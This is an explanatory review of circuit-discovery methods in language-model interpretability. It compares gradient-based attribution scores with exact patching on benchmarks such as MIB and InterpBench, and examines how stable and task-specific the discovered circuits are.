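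For a case study, they used the unpaired RelP score on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which earlier work had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. The metric was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it. On the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups for concepts such as "capital", "Texas" and "say Austin".

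They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, usually in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron from the group for saying a capital had a consistent role across the 50 questions in the dataset. In most of them, changing its activation alone switched the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

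These interventions confirm that the selected neurons affect the answer. However, Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions fitted the expected reasoning, and chose the multiplying factor separately for each group. The other 234 neurons also passed the attribution threshold, but their contributions are harder to understand. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

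## How the scores compare with interventions on benchmarks

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the papers that introduced them, each with its own prompts, models and measures. Benchmarks apply the same test to many methods. There are three kinds of test, and a method can do well on one and badly on another:

- **Agreement with patching:** patch each component or edge alone and compare the effect with its score.
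- **Circuit faithfulness:** select a circuit by score, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.
- **Circuit recovery:** take a model whose circuit is known in advance and check whether the scores rank its edges above the others.

Suppose a network's metric is 1.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Components A and B together supply 1.0, and either can supply all of it alone. C supplies 0.3, D supplies 0.2, and the other components do nothing. Corrupting only A or only B leaves the metric at 1.5, so exact patching gives both a score of zero. Another method gives them 0.5 each, and both methods score everything else correctly.

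| Method | Largest error on a single effect | Faithfulness of its top two components | AUC for recovering A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Split credit | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

Exact patching measures single effects perfectly by definition, but it selects C and D and can't distinguish A and B from the idle components.

Halving every score makes every estimate 50% too small but doesn't change the ranking, so the same circuits are selected. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found an 18% error on the five most important heads, but the top 20 heads by attribution patching still included 19 of the 20 with the largest patching effects.

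### MIB's tasks and measures

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare circuit methods on the same models and prompts. It covers 11 combinations of task and model:

| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits | Llama |
| Multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
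| ARC, grade-school science questions (easy set) | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC (challenge set) | Llama |

The first two tasks were chosen because they had been studied extensively, and the others because they had not. Each prompt is paired with a fixed corrupted version. In the indirect-object task, the corrupted version has a third name in place of the second mention of the repeated name, so neither original name is the right answer.

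Researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the parts that help a model do a task, while others want everything that affects its answer, including parts that work against it. Mueller and colleagues therefore define two measures. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method selects when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, and $f$ is its faithfulness, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

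CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is zero when the circuits match the full model at every size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. Both metrics average over sizes, so researchers don't have to choose a score threshold.

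A method whose circuits all matched the model exactly would have a CPR of 1. Higher values are possible because a circuit can leave out the parts of the model that oppose the right answer. A CPR of 2 means the circuits have, on average, twice the full model's effect, so a higher CPR may mean a less accurate copy of the model.

The averaging also gives very little weight to small circuits. The three largest sizes (20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) carry 85% of the weight, while circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer carry about 1.4%. A method whose circuits failed completely at sizes up to 1% and were perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of only about 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1% is more than 300 edges, so CMD can't show whether a method finds circuits small enough for a person to read.

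### Scores on MIB

The table shows CMD for the three combinations on which Mueller and colleagues ran every method. It also shows the AUC for recovering the circuit of a specially trained model. Lower CMD and higher AUC are better. Brackets show what replaced the clean activations when the edges were scored.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | AUC, known circuit |
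|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching (corrupted) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP (corrupted) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP (average) | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP (optimal constant) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG (corrupted) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on activations (corrupted) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
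| Attribution patching on whole components (corrupted) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned masks (corrupted) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the two prompts, does best overall on both CMD and CPR. In Llama, the largest model, however, plain EAP has the same or a lower CMD on four of the five tasks. EAP-IG has a higher CPR than plain EAP on all five, with 2.08 against 0.85 on indirect objects.

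This may be because the two measures use the scores differently. Circuits for CMD contain the edges with the largest absolute scores, while circuits for CPR contain the edges with the highest signed scores, which favors edges that support the answer. On indirect objects in Qwen, plain EAP's CMD of 0.15 is far better than random, but its CPR of 0.26 is no better than random. EAP evidently gave its largest scores to useful edges, but the signs of those scores may have been wrong.

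EAP has a lower CMD when edges are ablated with corrupted activations than with averages or optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because they also use corrupted activations to ablate the edges outside the circuit when they evaluate it. In the model with a known circuit, where the correct circuit doesn't depend on the type of ablation, the order reverses, although the differences are small. Corrupted activations therefore seem to give a lower CMD partly because the evaluation uses them too.

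Scores for whole components (heads and MLP layers) do poorly, partly because of how MIB measures circuit size. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small feeds 12 MLP layers, the output, and the queries, keys and values of 132 later heads, which makes 409 edges. That is more than 1% of the network's edges, so a 1% circuit cannot include even one such head.

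Learned-mask methods adjust a mask over all the edges together, as Yan and colleagues did for components, but the goal is to keep the model's predictions unchanged. The version in the table, uniform gradient sampling, comes from Li and Janson. It nearly matches EAP-IG on the indirect-object task but not on the multiple-choice task, and it needs too much memory for the larger models. On the indirect-object task, its CPR is 0.97 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in Qwen, close to the 1 that a perfect copy would score. Ranking by CPR still places it below methods whose circuits exaggerate the behaviour.

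### Why exact patching does not always win

Exact patching, which gradient scores approximate, does not always find better circuits than EAP-IG. It does better on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02 against 0.03 and a CPR of 2.30 against 1.85. In Qwen, it does far worse than EAP-IG on both tasks and both measures. On the known circuit, its AUC is 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

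Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact edge patching takes so long that they ran it on fewer examples, so its scores may be noisier. It also measures the effect of ablating each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together, as with A and B in the example above. These results don't show how much each reason contributes. Running EAP-IG on the same small set of examples would help separate them.

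Interactions can't be the only problem, because learned masks consider many edges at once and still don't come first.

### Models with built-in circuits

Nobody knows the complete circuit for a behaviour in an ordinary language model. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by building the circuit in. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, describe how most of these models are made:

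1. Write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.
2. Use a compiler called Tracr to turn the program into transformer weights.
3. Train a new transformer that preserves the program's computation and circuit, but has weights more like those of an ordinary trained model.

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained one model with a built-in circuit for the indirect-object task. Testing how well a method recovers that circuit can reveal missing parts that faithfulness scores can't, such as a backup component the model doesn't need while the main one works. In the table, EAP-IG recovers the circuit slightly less well than plain EAP, although its faithfulness scores are usually better. But this is a single model, and methods that work on it may not work as well on a model that developed its own circuit.

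Tan and colleagues used models with known circuits for training as well as testing. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph. The trained network then scores the edges of a model it has not seen. For each edge, it receives clean and corrupted activations and gradients from the clean run. EAP uses much the same inputs but combines them with a fixed formula, whereas the graph network learns from examples how to combine them. The network can also account for possible interactions between edges that enter the same component.

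Tan and colleagues had too few suitable models, so they trained 30 more candidates, eight of which passed their check. They used 25 cases to train and choose among 46 versions of the method, then tested the chosen version on 16 other cases. Its median AUC was 0.946. When they removed the connections through which the network passes information, the median fell only to 0.926, so most of the performance came from the features of the individual edges.

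Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph networks, to learn a mask for each transformer separately by preserving its output. This method doesn't train on known circuits, but its median AUC of 0.950 was just as good as that of the graph network that does. They also reran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two older mask methods, and describe both new approaches as competitive with these rather than better. They limit their conclusions to specially built models like the ones they tested. A graph network that learns from known circuits can't train on ordinary language models, and they have yet to test whether what it learns carries over to them.

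### The 2025 shared task

Researchers could enter their own methods in MIB at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit methods from three teams. The organisers scored the circuits on prompts that entrants could not see. For the indirect-object task, these prompts contained names and objects absent from the public data.

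All three teams tried to improve on existing scores or on the way of selecting circuits from them:

- **Combining scores.** Mondorf's team averaged the scores from EAP and two versions of integrated gradients. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for a learned mask, so that training would converge faster. Their best method averaged all four sets of scores.
- **Selecting edges.** Nikankin's team noticed that some edges had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and removed edges whose signs were unstable. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the highest positive scores, filled the rest by absolute value, and used an optimisation program instead of a greedy search to assemble the circuit.
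- **Scoring whole paths.** Brunello's team scored complete routes from the input embeddings to the output logits. Patching one edge affects every route that uses it, while their method removes or corrupts a single route.

| Method | CPR, indirect objects, GPT-2 | CPR, indirect objects, Qwen | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen | CMD, same three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.08 |
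| Combined scores | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 |
| Stable edges and new selection rule | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 |

Combining scores gave the highest CPR on each of these tasks, but the team did not apply the method to the two larger models. The improvements in CMD were mostly 0.01, except on multiple choice, where the test set has only 50 questions. The new selection rule also did well on most tasks in the larger models, but on multiple choice in Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

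Arad and colleagues are too generous in describing every submission as better than or comparable to the strongest earlier methods. Path scoring did well on indirect objects in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but in Qwen its CMD was 0.57 and its CPR was 0.35, not much better than random.

Nikankin's team improved circuits by changing the rule for which edges to keep, so a difference between two attribution methods on MIB may come from the selection rule as well as from the scores.

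### The disagreement over GIM

Edin and colleagues report that GIM, which changes the backward pass to account for interactions, gets the best circuit-localisation results on MIB. They base this on CPR, for which GIM averages 2.13 over the 11 combinations of task and model in MIB's public test set, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain EAP. GIM scores highest on all of them except indirect objects in GPT-2, where exact patching scores highest.

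Zhang and Wang tested how closely the scores for single heads match patching effects. In 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching. The next table compares the two sets of results for indirect objects on the three models that appear in both papers. The errors are for the five heads with the largest patching effects.

| Model | CPR: EAP | CPR: GIM | Error: attribution patching | Error: GIM |
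|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 2.24 | 18.07% | 54.71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.29 | 3.54 | 16.53% | 25.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 2.54 | 19.78% | 30.56% |

Both results can be right, because CPR depends on the signs and order of the edge scores, not their scale, while Zhang and Wang's measure penalises every score that is too large or too small. GIM changes the scale considerably. If a head affects the answer only by changing a later head's query, GIM halves its score twice, once where queries multiply keys and once where attention weights multiply values. This leaves the score at a quarter of its usual value, apart from the effect of the higher softmax temperature. Selection by rank can still work with such scores, but they will be poor estimates of the effect of patching that head.

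Scale is only part of the explanation, because routes pass through different numbers of halvings, which can also change the ranking. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, the one exception among the 13, GIM had a slightly lower error than attribution patching but was worse at identifying the most important heads.

GIM is also meant to capture joint effects, whereas Zhang and Wang patch one head at a time. They acknowledge this difference and say their result does not invalidate GIM for its intended use.

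GIM's lead on MIB is also narrower than claimed. On CMD, Edin and colleagues found it only comparable to EAP-IG. They suggest that GIM is better at telling supporting edges from opposing ones, which doesn't help on CMD because it selects edges by absolute score. They object that correctly detecting opposing edges can even worsen a method's CMD result, since adding those edges can make a circuit less faithful.

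The objection applies to the selection rule more than to CMD itself. CMD only measures how closely a circuit matches the model, and a method could use the signs of its scores to balance supporting and opposing edges, as Nikankin's team did. CPR also has a problem, since GIM's 3.54 in Gemma means that its circuits have, on average, about three and a half times the full model's effect. GIM is a good choice for finding edges that promote an answer, but there is little evidence that its circuits match the model more closely than EAP-IG's do.

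### How the ablation changes the result

In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score shifts with details of the ablation. One reason is that the ablation determines the formula's baseline, $m(\varnothing)$, which is the metric when nothing remains of the circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 for the full model and 1.8 for the circuit. If the ablated model has a logit difference of 0 between the names, faithfulness is 1.8/3.6 = 0.5. If the corrupted prompt makes that difference −3.6, favoring the wrong name, faithfulness is 5.4/7.2 = 0.75, even though the circuit's logit difference is the same.

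Changing the ablation method can also change the circuit's own logit difference. If a circuit omits a head like 4.11, which performs the same function on the clean and corrupted prompts, replacing the head's activations with corrupted ones hides the omission because it preserves that function. Replacing them with zeros may stop the circuit from working.

Citing Miller and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues note that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. MIB therefore fixes the corrupted prompt paired with each original, the metric and the type of ablation used in evaluation. This makes methods comparable, but their ranking might differ under another ablation.

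Researchers who adopt MIB's measures may also change them. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Their prompts gave a sentence about a slot machine showing the number, then a factual question with nine possible answers. For the control, they replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. Their metric was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the irrelevant number. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

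The ranking of methods was much the same as on MIB. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than plain EAP in seven of eight comparisons, and methods that score edges beat those that score whole components. But Owusu and colleagues clipped faithfulness values to between 0 and 1 before averaging. Their values of 0.92 to 0.97 for EAP-IG are therefore close to the maximum, while an unclipped CPR of 0.97 on MIB would be far below GIM's average. Clipping prevents a circuit from scoring above 1 by exaggerating the effect, but a circuit with twice the model's effect still gets the same score as one that matches it exactly.

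## Whether the circuits found are stable and specific

A claim such as "these 30 edges are how the model makes verbs agree with subjects" implies that other prompts for the task would have given roughly the same edges, and that the edges relate to agreement in particular. It also implies that a circuit that reproduces the model's answers does so in the same way as the model. None of this follows from accurate scores, and measuring faithfulness does not test it.

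### How much the circuit changes with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers want each edge's average effect over all prompts that belong to the task, but they only have the average over the prompts they collected:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[S(e,x,x')\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e,x_i,x'_i)$$

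Here $S$ is the effect of edge $e$ on one pair of clean and corrupted prompts. A selection rule then turns the averages into a circuit, which can magnify small differences. If two edges average 0.50 and 0.49 and the circuit can include only one of them, changing a few prompts may change which one is selected.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues made 100 resampled versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from it with replacement, so each version repeated some prompts and left out about a third of the originals. They ran EAP-IG on every version, on new datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either one). The last column shows how often the circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model.

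| Task and model | Resampled data | New datasets | Paraphrases | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
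| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested | 8% |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested | 80% |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested | 75% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Only the circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small reaches that level. This result is doubtful because they report both a KL divergence of zero from the full model, which would mean identical predictions, and an error of 8%.

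The low figures for Llama are weak evidence about the stability of good circuits, because a circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts is a poor description of it. The circuits were also tiny. In the tests of different settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, those for indirect objects had 3 to 12 edges, and replacing just one edge out of six lowers the overlap to 0.71.

Resampling also produced less overlap than new datasets did, which is odd. Resampling imitates drawing a new dataset, so the two should give similar results if the data are of the same size and kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But a new dataset contains sampling noise too, so the original data may instead have been smaller or of a different kind.

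The choice of settings mattered at least as much as the choice of prompts. For greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The versions differed in how they combined scores and in whether they compared activations with averages or with corrupted prompts. The circuits shared only three edges out of a possible ten, an overlap of 0.086 when the difference in size allowed at most 0.36. Even so, they matched the model about equally well, each disagreeing with it on about 20% of prompts.

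In another test, they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at levels from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. A circuit that appears at only one noise level may be a real response to that noise, but it is weak evidence about the task in general.

### When a change of circuit is informative

Some variation may come from the model rather than the method. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* looks for such variation in Gemma-2-2B on the addition of two numbers. It divides the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and scores every edge separately for each subtask. Instead of selecting edges, it keeps the full list of scores, which it calls a soft circuit, and compares two soft circuits by rank correlation. It defines a model as stable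 on a task if, for every division of the task under consideration, the expected correlation between the soft circuits of two randomly chosen subtasks exceeds a threshold.

When the study linked subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families: problems where both numbers had the same length, where their lengths differed by one digit, where the second number had a single digit, where the first number was longer, and where the second number was longer. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family.

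The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern. It was higher when the longer number came first, and in some cases reversing the order changed accuracy by more than 20%. A model that used one procedure for addition would be equally accurate in either order. The different circuits are consistent with different procedures, but the evidence is correlational because nobody changed the circuits to test whether accuracy would also change.

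A rank correlation over more than 79,000 edges is also hard to interpret, since most edges have almost no effect and their order is largely noise. The natural baseline is the correlation between edge scores computed for the same subtask on different prompts. Only a correlation below that baseline is evidence that the model's procedure has changed.

### Whether a task's circuit belongs to the task

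A circuit can be stable because it consists of parts the model needs for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC science questions. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and scores components with EAP-IG and RelP.

For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half the prompts, then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the components and once with single MLP neurons.

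| Components and method | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing the EAP-IG circuit for science questions hurts addition about as much as removing the one for addition does. Removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. The extra loss averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy with EAP-IG and 11% with RelP. So the EAP-IG circuits are important, but not specific to one task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, although removing the one for indirect objects had no effect on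 that task.

Whole MLP layers explain much of this. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 heads, so a circuit with 10% of the components contains most of the MLP layers. Zeroing them would probably stop the model from producing sensible text, whichever task the circuit was found for. Too few MLP layers also remain outside the circuit to form a random set with the same mix of MLP layers and heads, so the comparison with random sets is probably uneven for these models.

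The researchers also separated each pair of circuits into shared and unshared components, this time counting only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared components hurt performance most on every task except addition. Only the components unique to addition's circuit were clearly specific to their task, because removing them cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

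The low figures for neurons may exaggerate how much the model's computation changes from prompt to prompt. A circuit with 10% of the neurons in these models contains at least 22,900, while Arora and colleagues found that about 200 were enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. If the number is similar here, most neurons in each prompt's circuit have tiny scores, and their ranking would change from prompt to prompt even if the important neurons stayed the same. Even the study's smallest neuron circuits, with 1% of the neurons, had more than 2,000. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B had a similar specificity to neurons and only slightly more agreement between prompts.

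Low specificity can come from the model rather than the method. Gemma and Llama, for example, evidently use the same MLP layers for many tasks. It would be a mistake to present such shared components as an explanation of one task. Scoring the same components on a few unrelated tasks is enough to reveal that they are shared.

### Whether the highest-scoring circuit is the best one

A search for circuits usually assumes that higher faithfulness means a better account of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, argue that this can fail even when the search is perfect. Let $F$ be a circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, measured by how close its output probabilities are to the model's (as negative KL divergence). Let $Q$ be the share of new prompts on which it gives the same answer as the model. For two circuits of the same size, they call it misranking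 if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

If this happens, choosing the circuit with the highest $F$ can mean rejecting one that reproduces the model's answers better. More data or a better search for high $F$ would not help.

To rule out the search method as the cause, Geng and colleagues started from known circuits and randomly replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them, keeping the circuit size the same. They used four tasks in pretrained models and ten InterpBench models with built-in circuits. With corrupted activations outside the circuit, 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits were misranked in the pretrained models and 0.7–16.3% in the InterpBench models. With zeros outside the circuit instead, 53.4% of pairs were misranked on the greater-than task.

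They then compared circuits that discovery methods had produced, running each method 30 times per task. Edge-SP learns a mask over all the edges. The results below are for the four tasks in pretrained models. The shortfall is the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

| Method | Misranked, corrupted activations | Shortfall | Misranked, zeros | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
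| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

Most of these errors are small. $Q$ comes from 100 prompts, so a one-point shortfall is a single prompt. Many circuits were also nearly tied, with EAP-IG's circuits averaging 98% on indirect objects and almost 100% on greater-than. Since $F$ and $Q$ come from different prompts, sampling noise alone would put some pairs in the wrong order. But of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits in pretrained models with corrupted activations, 333 had a shortfall of at least 5 points.

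A disagreement between $F$ and $Q$ also doesn't always mean that $F$ is wrong. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.0008 but gives the wrong answer, while the second has a divergence of 0.80 and gives the right one. This counts as misranking by the definition above, but the first circuit is arguably the better copy of the model.

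Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation. Corrupting everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the order on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the components that receive outside signals was enough. This supports their explanation, but with so many attempts and such small gaps, some reversals would happen anyway. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how many. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute itself.

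None of these tests directly shows whether a circuit is the true mechanism. $Q$ also involves corrupting everything outside the circuit, and a circuit can give the model's answers for different reasons. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only a failure to rank behaviour correctly. On nine of their ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model slightly more often on average than the built-in circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. Choosing circuits by their agreement with the model's answers would therefore not have identified the built-in circuit.

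### Random sets and other controls

Removing any ten heads from a model usually does some harm, so showing that a particular ten matter requires comparing them with other sets of ten. A study that does not use gradients shows most clearly how many random sets this takes. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image and took the top 100. They obtained 12 such sets by varying the question, the images and the token positions where they read the attention.

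They compared each set with random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. Scores often favour certain layers, and removing heads there may do more or less damage than removing them elsewhere, so without this matching a method could beat random sets merely by picking the right layers.

One test forced the heads to attend to either the correct part of the image or a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. A single random set of heads could score anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and no chosen set did significantly better than its random sets. Two earlier studies of visual heads had each used only one random set, which could have made almost any result look good or bad.

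The other test stopped the heads from attending to the image. For two of the 12 sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while the average effect for 250 matched random sets was almost exactly zero. Kadir and Sonntag also tried removals that should cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads, and the effect was at most 0.025. The heads in these two sets are therefore necessary, although they are no better than random heads for steering the answer.

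The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the chosen set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05 for one test. But Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets, and correcting for this multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so the result could never have been significant with 20 random sets. With 250, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, which becomes 0.048 after correction.

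Predicting the direction of the damage before removing any heads also helps. Otherwise a researcher can explain any result afterwards, by saying that the heads supported the answer if it gets worse or that they were negative heads if it gets better. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped heads that tend to focus their attention on the same prompts, and required in advance that removing a group should raise the loss and lower both the accuracy and the right token's logit. Groups in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters passed. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the grouping matched known head types about three standard deviations better than chance, but the group failed the test because removing it lowered the loss.

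Xu used only five random sets per test, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.17. Standard deviations estimated from so few sets are also unreliable. One group scored 36 standard deviations above its random sets on loss, which Xu attributes to those sets happening to give almost identical results. Xu also used the same prompts to find the heads and to test the effect of removing them. Some components rank highly partly because of chance features of those prompts, so their measured effects will tend to shrink on new ones. Geng and colleagues and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoided this problem by using separate prompts.

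A researcher can repeat the search on resampled prompts and report, along with the overlap between circuits, a confidence interval for each edge's score and how often each edge enters the circuit. These results show whether the whole circuit changes or only its least important edges.

### What is the gradient's fault

Using gradients also adds some instability. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's true effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimate often exceeded its mean. EAP's scores varied less in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

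Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding stable circuits from such scores is precarious. However, these figures describe single prompts, and averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, the uncertainty is about 5% of the mean for exact patching and 10% for EAP. EAP would need four times as many prompts for the same precision, but would still use far less computation than exact patching. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. Méloux and colleagues' resampling tests also cover only EAP and its variants, so they don't show how much more stable circuits from exact patching would be.

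Disagreement between gradient methods is a more serious problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 with heads and MLP layers as components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. At least one of the two methods must often give results far from those of exact patching.

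The other faults do not depend on gradients. True effects vary between prompts, and any method has to turn averages into a selection. Misranking occurred with ACDC, which patches edges exactly, and with randomly edited circuits that no method had found. Kadir and Sonntag's attention scores gave two halves of the same data 96–99 of the top 100 heads in common, but typically only 49 of the 100 remained when the attention was read from different token positions. Exact patching would also give high scores to MLP layers that every task needs.

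An unstable ranking may still be a good shortlist of edges to patch. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits looked very different, but together they used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. Patching those 464 takes a seventieth of the runs needed to patch every edge. A few edges appeared in most of the circuits, including the one from the MLP in layer 10 to the output (91.5%) and the one from head 9.9 to the output (83.9%).

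This is a fair defence of using gradient scores to decide what to patch. It works best if the shortlist combines several runs, because only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and a single run would miss many of the rest. A shortlist can still omit important edges, but patching can show that a listed edge matters for these prompts. To claim that the edge belongs to a mechanism for this task, the researcher also has to patch it on other tasks.
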